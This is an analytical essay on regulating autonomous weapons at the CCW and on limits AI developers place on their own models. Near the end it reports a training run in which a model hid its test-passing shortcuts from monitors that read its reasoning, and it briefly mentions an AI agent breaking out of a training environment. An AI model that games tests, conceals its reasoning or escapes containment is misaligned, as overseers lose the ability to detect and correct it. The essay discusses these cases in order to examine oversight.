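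In 2023 the members gave the group the more definite task of formulating "a set of elements of an instrument", but "without prejudging its nature" (quoted in United Nations, 2025). The text could therefore become a treaty, a political declaration or nothing. The group had until the end of 2026 under its first three-year mandate (Permanent Representation of the Netherlands to the Conference on Disarmament, *IC LAWS UNGA Resolution 79/62*).

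The group adopted its report by consensus on 4 September 2026. Italy's Permanent Representation to the Conference on Disarmament announced that the 128 parties had agreed on the basic elements for defining autonomous weapons and their use. The Express Tribune (2026) reports that Nicole van Rooijen, who heads the campaign group Stop Killer Robots, accused the United States, Russia and their allies of trying to weaken the text.

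The review conference that November had to decide what to do with the result. Seven countries (Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama) wanted to negotiate a binding treaty within one year, according to Bot Mutiny's *UN Autonomous Weapons Treaty Talks Collapse in Geneva* (2026). Early in the week, a clear majority supported a more cautious proposal with a 2028 deadline. *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* (Løvold, 2026) describes how that majority gave way. Løvold writes for Lex International, which campaigns for a treaty, but the account is specific about the wording.

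| Stage | Text under discussion |
|---|---|
| Early in the week | Negotiate a legally binding protocol by 2028 |
| Thursday evening | "Consider and formulate" appears as an alternative to "negotiate", and "instrument or instruments" as an alternative to "protocol" |
| Friday afternoon | Negotiate a "framework protocol", mainly to specify and codify existing law |
| Friday night | An instrument with "binding and non-binding elements" |
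| Saturday, about 2:00 | "Negotiate, by consensus, an instrument, including prohibitions and restrictions" |
| Saturday, by 3:30 | "Elaborate" replaces "negotiate", and the prohibitions and restrictions disappear |

Russia's delegation reportedly said it had no instructions from Moscow to accept any negotiations. The CCW decides by consensus, so one refusal was enough to block them. The final decision asks members to "elaborate, by consensus, an instrument" by 2028. The 2021 mandate already used "elaborate", but for "possible measures", which are somewhat less definite than an instrument. The decision leaves open whether the instrument will be binding or prohibit anything. Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, still called the decision a "significant achievement", ABC News reports.

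### Where the states stand

Russia has been the most open opponent. Hiebert's *Prospects Have Dimmed for Autonomous Weapons Guardrails* quotes a Russian diplomat who said in 2023 that many delegations prioritized human control, but that for Russia "the priorities are somewhat different".

The United States also opposed a commitment to binding rules. Its defense secretary, Pete Hegseth, promised "maximum lethality, not tepid legality" in 2025, and in a January 2026 memo he called for removing bureaucratic barriers to the military use of AI. His department has since blacklisted the AI developer Anthropic, which refused to license its models for fully autonomous weapons. The American position has hardened quickly since 2024, when the United States was among more than 60 countries that endorsed a non-binding plan for responsible military AI at a summit in Seoul. At the next summit, in Spain,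 it refused to sign, and only 35 of the 85 participating countries did.

China's position is less clear. Rosert and Sauer report that some observers have read its signals since April 2018 as support for a ban on using the weapons, but not on building them. Such a ban would let China keep developing them in case a rival broke the rule. Hiebert calls China's stance strategically ambiguous and cites Georgetown University researchers who analysed thousands of Chinese military procurement requests. They found prototypes meant to identify and strike targets on land, at sea and in space.

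Israel opposed binding rules too, according to The News International's *'Killer robots': Nations agree to talks on new rules within two years* (2026). Lex International counts India among the main opponents of negotiations.

On the other side, Rosert and Sauer counted 30 CCW members in favour of a ban in 2020. By September 2026, 76 states, 70 of them CCW members, supported moving to negotiations, according to Human Rights Watch's *UN talks on killer robots ends with calls for negotiations growing* (2026). Halfway through the November conference, the campaign announced that 98 states favoured a legally binding instrument. These counts measure different things, since a state can want a binding treaty without wanting a ban, but support has clearly grown.

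More than a third of all states also support it, and Finnemore and Sikkink say norms tend to reach a tipping point at about a third. But the largest developers of these weapons are not among the supporters.

### Did campaigners copy the wrong bans?

Rosert and Sauer argued in 2020 that the campaign was using a strategy designed for other weapons. They compared it with the campaigns against blinding lasers and landmines, and found that its lobbying, coalition-building and expert advice worked much as they had in those campaigns, but that its message suited the subject less well. "Blinding is cruel" and "mines maim civilians" are simple statements about familiar injuries. Autonomous weapons cause no characteristic wound, because a missile does the same damage whether a person or a machine chose the target. There were also no photographs of victims, and the phrase "killer robots" drew attention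 but made the weapons sound like science fiction.

A more basic difficulty is that autonomy is a function, not a type of weapon. An army can add it to almost any drone, vehicle or missile, and switch it on for one task and off for the next. Campaigners could point to a landmine and say that nobody should own one, but they cannot easily do this with software that may or may not be running.

Rosert and Sauer also thought the campaign depended too heavily on the argument that machines cannot tell civilians from fighters. That argument had worked against landmines, which cannot be improved once buried, but better software could make it obsolete for autonomous weapons. They recommended arguing instead that letting a machine decide to kill violates human dignity, and asking for a duty to keep weapons under human control rather than a ban on a category of weapons.

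The logic is sound, because the dignity objection holds however accurate the weapons become, unlike the targeting objection. But Rosert and Sauer also expected the dignity argument to provoke a stronger public reaction, whereas accuracy influenced respondents far more than dignity did in the drone experiments described earlier. The dignity argument would therefore last longer but may persuade fewer people at the start. Campaigners could use both arguments, but they would have to present the targeting problem as a reason to act soon and not as the reason for the ban. Otherwise they will seem to concede part of their case each time accuracy improves.

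Human Rights Watch's 2015 memorandum already contained much of a reply to the criticism, which came five years later. Besides objecting to poor targeting, Human Rights Watch argued that scientific uncertainty is no reason to wait when a weapon is likely to cause serious harm, and it warned that autonomous weapons would spread. It quoted an open letter from more than 3,000 AI and robotics researchers, who feared that the weapons would become "the Kalashnikovs of tomorrow" and would be ideal for assassinations or for killing a particular ethnic group.

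This argument is the campaign's best answer, because better targeting makes the danger worse. A dictator who wants to kill the members of one minority needs a weapon that can recognise them. The objection is still about consequences, but a lower error rate does not remove it. Its weakness is that it depends on a forecast about who will get the weapons. A treaty might also do little to stop the people the campaign worries about most, though fewer weapons in production would mean fewer to steal or buy.

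The campaign has also moved towards what Rosert and Sauer recommended. They noted that it had begun to call for a duty of human control in 2019. More recently, Stop Killer Robots has supported both prohibitions and regulations, and describes what it opposes as "digital dehumanisation". Support among states grew over the same period. We cannot tell whether the new message caused this growth, because the war in Ukraine and rapid progress in AI also made the subject more urgent.

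Rosert and Sauer's advice about procedure still looks sound. They pointed out that the CCW's founding treaty does not strictly require consensus, and suggested that members press for majority voting. In the landmine negotiations, two-thirds of participants could pass a decision. Under that rule, 86 of the CCW's 128 members would have had to vote in favor. If the 98 supporters included the same share of members as the 76 had in September, about 90 of them could have voted, just enough to pass a mandate to negotiate. Russia and the United States might have walked out, and the vote would not have bound them to the resulting treaty.

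### Where a treaty could draw the line

A treaty might forbid autonomous weapons aimed at people but allow those aimed at tanks, ships and incoming missiles. The 1997 landmine treaty similarly bans mines that a person sets off but not those designed for vehicles. Some of the allowed weapons would be easy to recognise from the outside, such as heavy missiles built to pierce armour and systems that intercept missiles. But a small drone with an explosive charge could attack either a truck or a man standing next to it, and its list of targets may be the only thing that determines which. Such a treaty would also protect soldiers on foot but not those inside tanks.

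A lower error rate would not by itself undermine this line, because someone who objects to a machine selecting people as targets would object even when it selects the right ones. Defenders of these weapons could still argue that a precise machine would spare bystanders, and a government under attack might find that persuasive. But they would be asking for an exception to a rule whose purpose has not changed.

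Rosert and Sauer prefer a requirement of human control, which avoids defining a category of weapon. It is the hardest of these lines to observe because, as they note, an autonomous weapon may look just like a remotely operated one. Fujimoto and Benz (2026), in *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks*, describe how inspectors handled a comparable problem under a Cold War treaty that banned the Soviet SS-20 missile but not the SS-25. The two looked identical from outside, so the inspectors measured the neutrons from their warheads. Human control produces no signal that an instrument can detect. Inspectors could ask for records of who approved each strike and how long it took, but those records would come from the army being inspected.

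Even an accurate record may show very little control. An officer who approves 200 targets in an hour has an average of 18 seconds for each. A treaty would therefore have to specify what the person must know and how much time they must have, and armies are least likely to agree on those details.

A lower error rate leaves the duty of human approval in place but weakens one reason for it. Suppose a supervisor catches half of a machine's mistakes. If the machine makes ten mistakes in every 100 strikes, the supervisor prevents five per 100 strikes. If it makes only one, the supervisor prevents one per 200 strikes, but approval still delays each strike by the same amount. Bode and Huelss quote a US Marine Corps lawyer who thought human decision-making might prove "counterproductive" in a war against an equally strong enemy. As machines improve, armies will have more reason to treat approval as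 a formality, so the duty is more likely to weaken in practice than to be repealed.

A ban on unpredictable weapons would be the easiest to accept, because commanders do not want weapons that surprise them. For the same reason, it would ask them to give up little. It would also be difficult to check. Fujimoto and Benz say that methods for reading a neural network's inner workings cannot yet provide evidence that experts would generally accept as conclusive, so inspectors would have to rely on tests. If a weapon fails with probability p in each independent trial, the chance of n trials without a failure is

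(1 − p)ⁿ

Testers need about 3,000 trials without a failure to be 95 percent confident that p, the chance of failure in each trial, is below one in a thousand. If p were one in a thousand, the chance of seeing no failures in that many trials would be about 5 percent. The result holds only for conditions like those in the tests, and an enemy will try to create different ones. Each software update could also require new tests.

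People may also disagree about what has to be predictable. Bode and Huelss quote British military doctrine from 2017 that an autonomous aircraft's overall activity will be predictable although "individual actions may not be". A general might accept that, but a family living under the flight path would care about the individual actions. Of the three lines of argument, this one is the most vulnerable to technical progress. A low error rate alone would not answer the objection, because an unpredictable weapon can be accurate on average. But an army would answer it completely if it could show that the weapon behaves reliably in realistic tests.

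A limit on weapons aimed at people therefore looks the most promising, because it is partly visible and does not depend on how well the weapons perform. It also requires the largest sacrifice from an army that wants to use autonomous drones against infantry. Lena Trabucco, in an essay for the Hoover Institution, observes that efforts to ban a technology usually collapse once the technology becomes central to military power.

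### Practice as a source of norms

While diplomats negotiate limits on autonomous weapons, armies may be deciding through their own practice which uses are acceptable. Bode and Huelss distinguish the public norms that governments debate from "procedural norms", the standards of efficiency by which organisations such as armies judge how to work. Autonomous weapons do well by those standards because they react quickly and don't tire. Officers therefore adopt them, and routine use changes what people consider an acceptable way to use force. Bode and Huelss think this happened with drones, which became the preferred instrument of American security policy.

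Definitions can help the process. In its 2017 doctrine, Britain reserved the word "autonomous" for systems able to understand "higher-level intent", which no existing weapon could do. It could then promise never to develop autonomous armed aircraft while remaining free to build ones that most specialists would call autonomous. It also promised that its weapons would always be under human control, meaning that a person would help set "appropriate parameters". Under that reading, a programmer working months before a battle might count as the human in control.

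Trabucco makes a more careful case for a broad understanding of control. She argues that lawyers who review a weapon before an army deploys it also exercise human judgement over it. This is true, and a good review could keep a dangerous system out of service. But a lawyer cannot know who will be on a particular street a year later. If governments accept review as a substitute for a decision during the attack, they can keep using the phrase "human control" without most of what campaigners mean by it.

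Chesterman (2026), in *Architecture Without an Architect?*, writes that many governments have quietly tolerated Ukraine's use of autonomous weapons because they sympathise with its defence against Russia. He compares this with NATO's 1999 intervention in Kosovo, which some lawyers called "illegal but legitimate". Russia later cited such arguments when it annexed Crimea and when it invaded Ukraine in 2022. Governments that stay silent about a friendly country's use of a weapon will find it awkward to condemn the same use by an enemy.

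Silence is weaker evidence here than it was for drones and assassination, because no specific rule forbids autonomous weapons and so Ukraine has not broken one. The weapons could also have spread because they are militarily useful, without any change in norms. And support for a treaty rose as the weapons appeared on battlefields, when it should have fallen if practice simply determined what states think is right. However, supporters have moved from asking for a ban towards a mixture of bans and regulations. States may therefore be demanding less even as more of them support a treaty, which would fit the argument that practice shapes what they think is right. Comparing what the same governments proposed in 2018 and in 2026 would show whether their idea of sufficient human control has narrowed.

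### A veto needs no argument

A treaty may still be possible despite the outcome in Geneva. The CCW also failed to ban landmines, and dissatisfied governments finished a treaty elsewhere in 1997. Only 25 states supported the declaration on cluster munitions that Sweden presented at an earlier CCW review conference, but that campaign also succeeded outside the CCW. In 2020 Rosert and Sauer advised against taking autonomous weapons to another forum, because the campaign had too few supporters and no influential state to lead it. The campaign now has far more supporters and seven governments willing to propose a text, though probably none of the seven has enough influence over the armies that matter.

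The talks are poor evidence about whether a norm can withstand the claim that autonomous weapons reduce harm, because the consensus rule let a state block a treaty without persuading anyone that its weapons save lives. In Løvold's account of the final days, delegations fought over verbs and legal status, not over whether machines shoot more accurately than soldiers. If the treaty's supporters start negotiations elsewhere, governments that want to keep the weapons will no longer have a veto. They will have to discourage other states from joining, and one of their main arguments will be that autonomous weapons spare civilians.

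## Limits that AI developers set on their own systems

An AI developer can limit how people use its systems without waiting for 128 governments to agree. But it can also drop the limit at any time, and it cannot stop a rival from selling what it refuses to sell. Since 2018, several developers have withheld systems or barred uses that others said would save lives or protect a country. Each of these limits began as one company's policy, and would become a norm only if developers came to expect it of one another and criticised any company that ignored it.

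### Google's weapons pledge

In 2018 thousands of Google employees protested against Project Maven, a Pentagon programme that used Google's software to analyse drone footage. They said in a letter that Google should not be in the business of war. According to EPIC's *Google Rolls Back Responsible AI Principles, Breaking Promise to Limit Military Use* (2025), Google did not renew the contract. Its chief executive, Sundar Pichai, also listed uses of AI that the company would not pursue. DatacenterDynamics reports that the list included weapons and other technologies "whose principal purpose or implementation" was to injure people, and surveillance that violated international norms.

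Google's pledge ruled out less than its employees had protested against. Google could have argued that the wording still allowed Maven, because labelling cars and people in a video is not principally a way to injure anyone. A defender of Maven could also have said that better analysis would help the military avoid attacking the wrong people, but that would not have satisfied employees who wanted no part in drone strikes, however accurate.

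Google deleted the list on 4 February 2025, a few weeks after Pichai attended President Trump's inauguration, according to Fortune's *Google axes its promise not to use AI for weapons or surveillance* (2025). The new principles instead promise "appropriate human oversight" and due diligence, the Jersey Evening Post (2025) reports. *Google nixes language on weapons in AI principles* (Love, Solon and Alba, 2025) quotes Google's explanation that "democracies should lead in AI development". This argument is about rivals, like the one made by the states that left the landmine treaty, and does not depend on AI weapons hurting fewer people. Google also had a commercial motive, since Amazon and Microsoft had made no such pledge and could compete for the same military work.

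The pledge lasted less than seven years, and nobody outside Google could enforce it. But Google openly deleted the promise instead of ignoring it, which suggests that its managers expected people to hold them to it.

### Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon

Anthropic's contracts with the Pentagon barred the use of its model, Claude, for mass surveillance of Americans and in weapons that select and attack targets without human involvement. In January 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth told his department to put "any lawful use" into its AI contracts. On 24 February he gave Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, three days to accept, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Challenge to Pentagon's Supply Chain Risk Label* (2026). Anthropic refused on 26 February.

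The two limits rest on different kinds of objection. Amodei (2026) calls mass domestic surveillance "incompatible with democratic values" in *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War*. American agencies can already buy records of people's movements, web browsing and associations without a warrant. Each record reveals little, but a powerful model could combine them into a detailed picture of the life of every person in the population. Better model performance would make this surveillance more harmful, so the objection is close to categorical.

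Anthropic's objection to autonomous weapons rests mostly on conditions that could change. Amodei writes that today's models are "simply not reliable enough" for such weapons, but that the weapons may one day be critical to national defence. Anthropic offered to work with the Pentagon on making the models more reliable. Amodei also wanted oversight and guardrails that do not yet exist, but a government could supply those later. Anthropic is therefore only a temporary ally of the campaigners in Geneva who object to any machine choosing whom to kill.

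The Pentagon argued mainly about who should decide. Its spokesman, Sean Parnell, said it had no interest in mass surveillance of Americans, which is illegal, or in autonomous weapons that operate without human involvement, DW reports. If so, Anthropic's limits would have ruled out little that the Pentagon wanted to do. But Fortune (2026) points out that the two sides may have defined "autonomous" and "surveillance" differently. Anthropic turned down a late compromise because, its spokesperson told Fortune, the wording would have let the military disregard the safeguards "at will".

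Claims about saving lives played a smaller part. The Washington Post reported that officials had asked whether the military could use Claude to help shoot down a nuclear missile. Anthropic replied that all its proposed terms allowed missile defence. The example suited the Pentagon because human reactions may be too slow to stop a missile, and a missile has nobody inside to kill. It therefore does little to justify weapons aimed at people.

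The Pentagon also distrusted a supplier that could change its product. Under Secretary Emil Michael wrote that Anthropic could alter Claude's guardrails. He also said an Anthropic executive had questioned a contractor's use of Claude in a sensitive operation abroad, apparently the capture of Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro. Michael said this raised concern that the company might disable its software. Anthropic suggested that the episode was a misunderstanding and said it had no remote "kill switch". It later said that its limits concerned broad areas of use and that operational decisions belonged to the military.

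On 3 March Hegseth declared that Claude presented a "supply chain risk", and three days later his department ordered staff to remove Anthropic's products within 180 days. The government had used two laws against the company. On 27 August Judge Rita Lin struck down the designation under one law. According to *The Pentagon can stop buying Claude* (Popular AI, 2026), the government could stop buying Claude, but it could not punish Anthropic for refusing its terms and criticising it in public. On 25 September a federal appeals court upheld the designation under the other law by two votes to one.

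Bot Mutiny reports that the appeals court's majority accepted that Anthropic might have "noble intentions" but held that the law "turns on what Anthropic does, not why". Each time Anthropic trains a new version of Claude, it shapes what Claude will do, and the Pentagon needs new versions. A developer keeps its limits in force through this control, which the majority treated as the security risk. Judge Karen Henderson, dissenting, thought the law covered deliberate subversion but not restrictions that a contractor states openly.

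In October Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear its Pentagon case (Constantin, 2026, *Anthropic asks the full appeals court to rehear its Pentagon case*). Morse argues that the court's record suggests it will probably agree (2026, *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*).

Rivals did not keep the same limits. Elon Musk's xAI had already accepted the Pentagon's terms. OpenAI announced its own agreement within days of Anthropic's refusal and said it shared Anthropic's concerns. The contract language it published allowed use for all lawful purposes, but barred its models from independently directing autonomous weapons where law, regulation or department policy requires human control. The Pentagon writes that policy, so it can loosen much of the limit without renegotiating the contract.

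Anthropic gave up revenue and influence to keep its limits, which is good evidence that it meant them. But the Pentagon could buy similar models elsewhere, so the refusal did not deprive it of the capability. The refusal may also have made it harder for the next company to refuse. Henderson warned that whoever replaced Anthropic would have to accept Hegseth's demands or risk the same label.

### Axon's drone for schools

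Axon, which makes the Taser, made a more direct claim to save lives. Its chief executive, Rick Smith, announced plans for a small drone armed with a Taser on 2 June 2022, nine days after a gunman killed nineteen children and two teachers at a school in Uvalde, Texas. Schools could install the drones, and a remote operator would fly one at an attacker. Axon said the system could disable a gunman in less than 60 seconds. The police in Uvalde had waited more than an hour before confronting the gunman there.

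Axon's ethics board of outside experts had been considering a much narrower plan, a trial in which police would use the drone only where it might save an officer from having to fire a gun. A few weeks before Smith's announcement, the board voted 8 to 4 against even this trial. The school plan surprised the board's members, and nine of them resigned. They said the plan had no realistic chance of solving the problem of mass shootings, and they objected to the constant surveillance it would require. Smith paused the project the day before they announced their resignations.

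The surveillance objection concerns the difference between harm per use and total harm. The drone might fire once in a school's history, or never, but the cameras that guide it would watch every pupil on every school day. Police who owned such drones might also use them in other situations, much as carrying Tasers led officers in the English trial to use more force of all kinds. Someone could raise these objections and still accept that the drone could stop a particular gunman.

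The resignations embarrassed Axon, but the plan also had practical weaknesses. A drone has to get through closed doors and hit a moving person in a crowded corridor, so Smith may have paused a project that would have failed anyway. In 2025 Florida's legislature funded a trial of school drones from another company, Campus Guardian Angel. These drones are meant to distract a gunman, pepper-spray him or fly into him.

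Axon later relaxed another limit that the board had recommended. In 2019 it had agreed to keep facial recognition off its body cameras, but in December 2025 police in Edmonton, Canada, began testing Axon cameras that had it.

### Models that find software flaws

An AI model that can find flaws in software helps both defenders and attackers. A defender has to find a flaw before repairing it, and often writes a working attack to prove that the flaw is serious and to check that the repair works. An attacker also needs to find the flaw and have a working attack, so a developer that trained its model to refuse to help with these tasks would hinder both. Attackers can also learn about a flaw from its repair by comparing the old and new versions of the program, then attack computers that still run the old one.

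Who gets the model first can matter more than how good it is. Suppose a program has k serious flaws. Defenders find and repair each one with probability d, and attackers find each remaining one with probability a. If these events are independent, the chance that attackers find at least one flaw they can use is

1 − (1 − a(1 − d))ᵏ

The table uses invented numbers for a program with 20 flaws.

| Who has the model | Flaws defenders repair | Remaining flaws attackers find | Chance that attackers find at least one |
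|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody | 50% | 5% | 40% |
| Everyone at once | 90% | 50% | 64% |
| Defenders only | 90% | 5% | 10% |
| Everyone, after defenders have had a head start | 99% | 50% | 10% |

In this example, releasing the model to everyone at once makes the program less safe, even though defenders become much better at their work. A head start fixes this only if defenders use it to repair nearly everything. If they repaired 95 percent instead of 99, the chance would be 40 percent, the same as without the model.

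In April 2026 Anthropic decided against a general release of Claude Mythos Preview, a model that had found serious flaws in every major operating system and web browser. Through Project Glasswing, it gave the model to about a dozen partners, including Apple and Microsoft, and to more than 40 other organisations that maintain important software. A week later OpenAI opened a similar capability to many more people, with plans to give thousands of individual defenders, after checking their identities, a version of its model that refused fewer security requests. By October, Google's *Gemini 4 Argon* (2026), a safety report on its new model, had also described a trusted-access scheme, the Fairwind Program.

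Developers therefore admitted more defenders during 2026 because of the defensive benefit, but they kept checks on who could use the least restricted versions. This exception by type of user resembles the one for police who carry expanding bullets. It is harder to contain because a verified defender may be dishonest or lose a password, whereas police forces do not usually supply ammunition to criminals. The limit also depends on what rivals release. Once anybody can download an equally capable model, withholding one mostly deprives defenders who obey the rules, including small hospitals and volunteer programmers who may never have been on a list of partners.

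### A penalty that only seemed to help

Developers also limit how they train their models. Many models write out their reasoning before they answer, and people can read it to look for misbehaviour, such as a shortcut that passes a test without doing the task. Google avoids punishing a model for reasoning that mentions a shortcut, even though such punishment seems an obvious way to make the model safer. Google has evidence from an accident that supports this choice.

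Dragan and Popa (2026), in *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely*, describe a training run that accidentally applied its penalty for shortcuts to the model's written reasoning. The model then discussed shortcuts much less often, but it left a larger share of the shortcuts it took unmentioned. Anyone who counted only the shortcuts mentioned in the reasoning would have greatly overestimated the improvement, and the reasoning would have been less informative for later checks.

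The case for this restraint is that the gain is partly false, so developers don't have to give up a real benefit on principle. If a penalty demonstrably removed the unmentioned shortcuts too, it would be hard to object to. The restraint may also be closer to a shared norm than the military limits are. OpenAI's researchers reported a similar effect in March 2025, and that July researchers from several competing companies jointly urged developers to keep written reasoning useful for monitoring. Google's public explanation of its accident is consistent with such a norm, although Google could simply have found the result interesting.

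### Limiting what a model can do at all

The 1995 protocol bans lasers "specifically designed" to blind people permanently. A general AI model has no such specific purpose to ban. Training it to repair a hospital's software also trains it to break into that software, and a model that can describe a photograph for a blind person can also describe drone footage for a targeting officer. The developer may intend only the first use in each case, but the second requires no separate component that an inspector could find or a designer could leave out. Developers therefore restrict something other than the model's purpose, and each method has its own weakness.

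| Method | Example | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Contract term | Anthropic's two exclusions | The customer can buy from a rival |
| Trained refusal | A public model that will not write a working attack | It hinders defenders too, and users may get around it |
| Screening of users | Project Glasswing | A trusted user may be dishonest or careless |
| Cap on capability | The limits OpenAI proposed in November 2026 | Everyone loses the benefits of a more capable model |

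A cap applies whatever a capability is for. In OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, published on 30 November 2026, Sam Altman and Greg Brockman propose limits on how far superintelligence may exceed human ability. They also call it imperative to keep building smarter models, arguing that AI is already helping to find treatments for diseases and defend against cyberattacks. Their limits would loosen as safety methods improve and people become more capable, and a developer would have to show that it had adequate safeguards before passing each one.

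Altman and Brockman propose limits that better safeguards would remove, though they sound categorical when they write that they would rather never build superintelligence than surrender humanity's control over its future. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*, notes that the proposal does not specify the first limit, name anyone to check compliance or set a penalty. Downes (2026), in *People must remain in control of the future*, thinks it amounts to no limits. That judgment is too harsh if OpenAI's account of its own conduct is right. Constantin reports that the company suspended work on its strongest models in September after an AI agent had broken out of a training environment, and that OpenAI describes the resulting competitive disadvantage as real. But a pause after an accident is easier to justify than one before anything has gone wrong.

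OpenAI suggests measuring capability by perplexity, which describes how well a model predicts text. Suppose a text has N tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and the model gave probability pᵢ to the token that actually came in position i. Then

loss = −(1/N) × (ln p₁ + ln p₂ + … + ln p_N)

perplexity = e^loss

If a model gives probabilities of 1/2, 1/4 and 1/8 to three tokens, its perplexity is 4, the same as if it had chosen each time among four equally likely tokens. Better predictions give a lower perplexity. A fair comparison of two companies' models would require testing both on the same text, divided into tokens in the same way, that neither model had seen in training.

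Perplexity has one clear advantage over the amount of computation used in training, the measure earlier rules relied on, because it can reflect gains from using computation more efficiently. Caputo (2025), in *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier*, warned that rules based on computation assume capability comes from scaling up pretraining, the stage in which a model learns to predict text, while developers were turning to other methods. According to a Chinese news report, 凤凰网's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish has since disclosed that most of the Claude models released in 2026 each took fewer than 10²⁶ operations to train. California's 2025 law on advanced AI uses that figure as its threshold. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, quotes one reaction that perplexity improves on computation because much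 recent progress has come from greater efficiency.

On 22 November OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, argued for perplexity as a shared measure and published his company's figures, 凤凰网 reports. Anthropic's chief scientist answered him on 4 December with Anthropic's figures and an offer to collaborate. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, agrees that developers must not let AI improve itself without human oversight, and calls loss an excellent research tool. But Kaplan argues that a limit based on loss would ignore reinforcement learning, the later stage of training that teaches models to write code and solve scientific problems. Kaplan also argues that developers could easily manipulate the measure, and that a cap would push them to do more reinforcement learning, so that two models with the same perplexity could differ greatly in what they can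 do.

The bullet and laser treaties faced a similar problem. Delegates in 1899 could name a visible feature, the bullet's incomplete jacket, that closely matched what they wanted to stop. Perplexity is easy to state but only loosely tracks the danger. A direct test of dangerous abilities would track it better but leave developers more to dispute. Both companies have published their figures voluntarily, so outsiders can compare them, but they can't check a model that a company keeps private.

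### Company policy and shared norm

Some reactions to the Pentagon dispute look like signs of a norm. OpenAI defended its agreement by saying that it shared Anthropic's limits, and the Pentagon denied wanting the uses that Anthropic had excluded. Both evidently expected people to disapprove of those uses. Some customers stopped using ChatGPT in protest, and OpenAI soon amended its agreement with clearer wording on domestic surveillance. The D.C. Circuit's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026) records that employees of OpenAI and Google, acting in their personal capacities, filed a brief in support of Anthropic, alongside retired military officers and former national security officials.

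None of this stopped the sales. There seems to be a shared expectation that a developer should not openly help a government watch its whole population or let machines kill without human control. There is much less agreement that a developer should give up a contract when a government insists on deciding for itself what those limits mean. The employees' brief suggests that the stricter view has support among the people who build the models, as it did at Google in 2018, but their managers decide whether to sign the contracts.

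These cases show that a developer can keep a limit for months at considerable expense, and that limits often end for reasons other than a claim that the capability saves lives. Google cited competition between countries when it dropped its pledge, and the Pentagon insisted on its authority. The life-saving claim was most convincing in cybersecurity, where developers screened users and then admitted more of them. But companies publicise the refusals that make them look good, and a developer that quietly turns down or accepts a contract may leave no public record, so we cannot infer how common restraint is from the famous refusals.

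Outsiders can later check whether Anthropic acts on its stated reasons. If it does, it will relax its limit on autonomous weapons once its models are reliable enough and the government provides the oversight Amodei asked for, but it will keep its limit on mass surveillance. Relaxing both limits under pressure would suggest that the company had treated them as bargaining positions, while keeping both after those conditions are met would suggest that its objection to the weapons was more categorical than Amodei said. Another developer turning down the same contract after seeing what happened to Anthropic would be better evidence of a shared norm.
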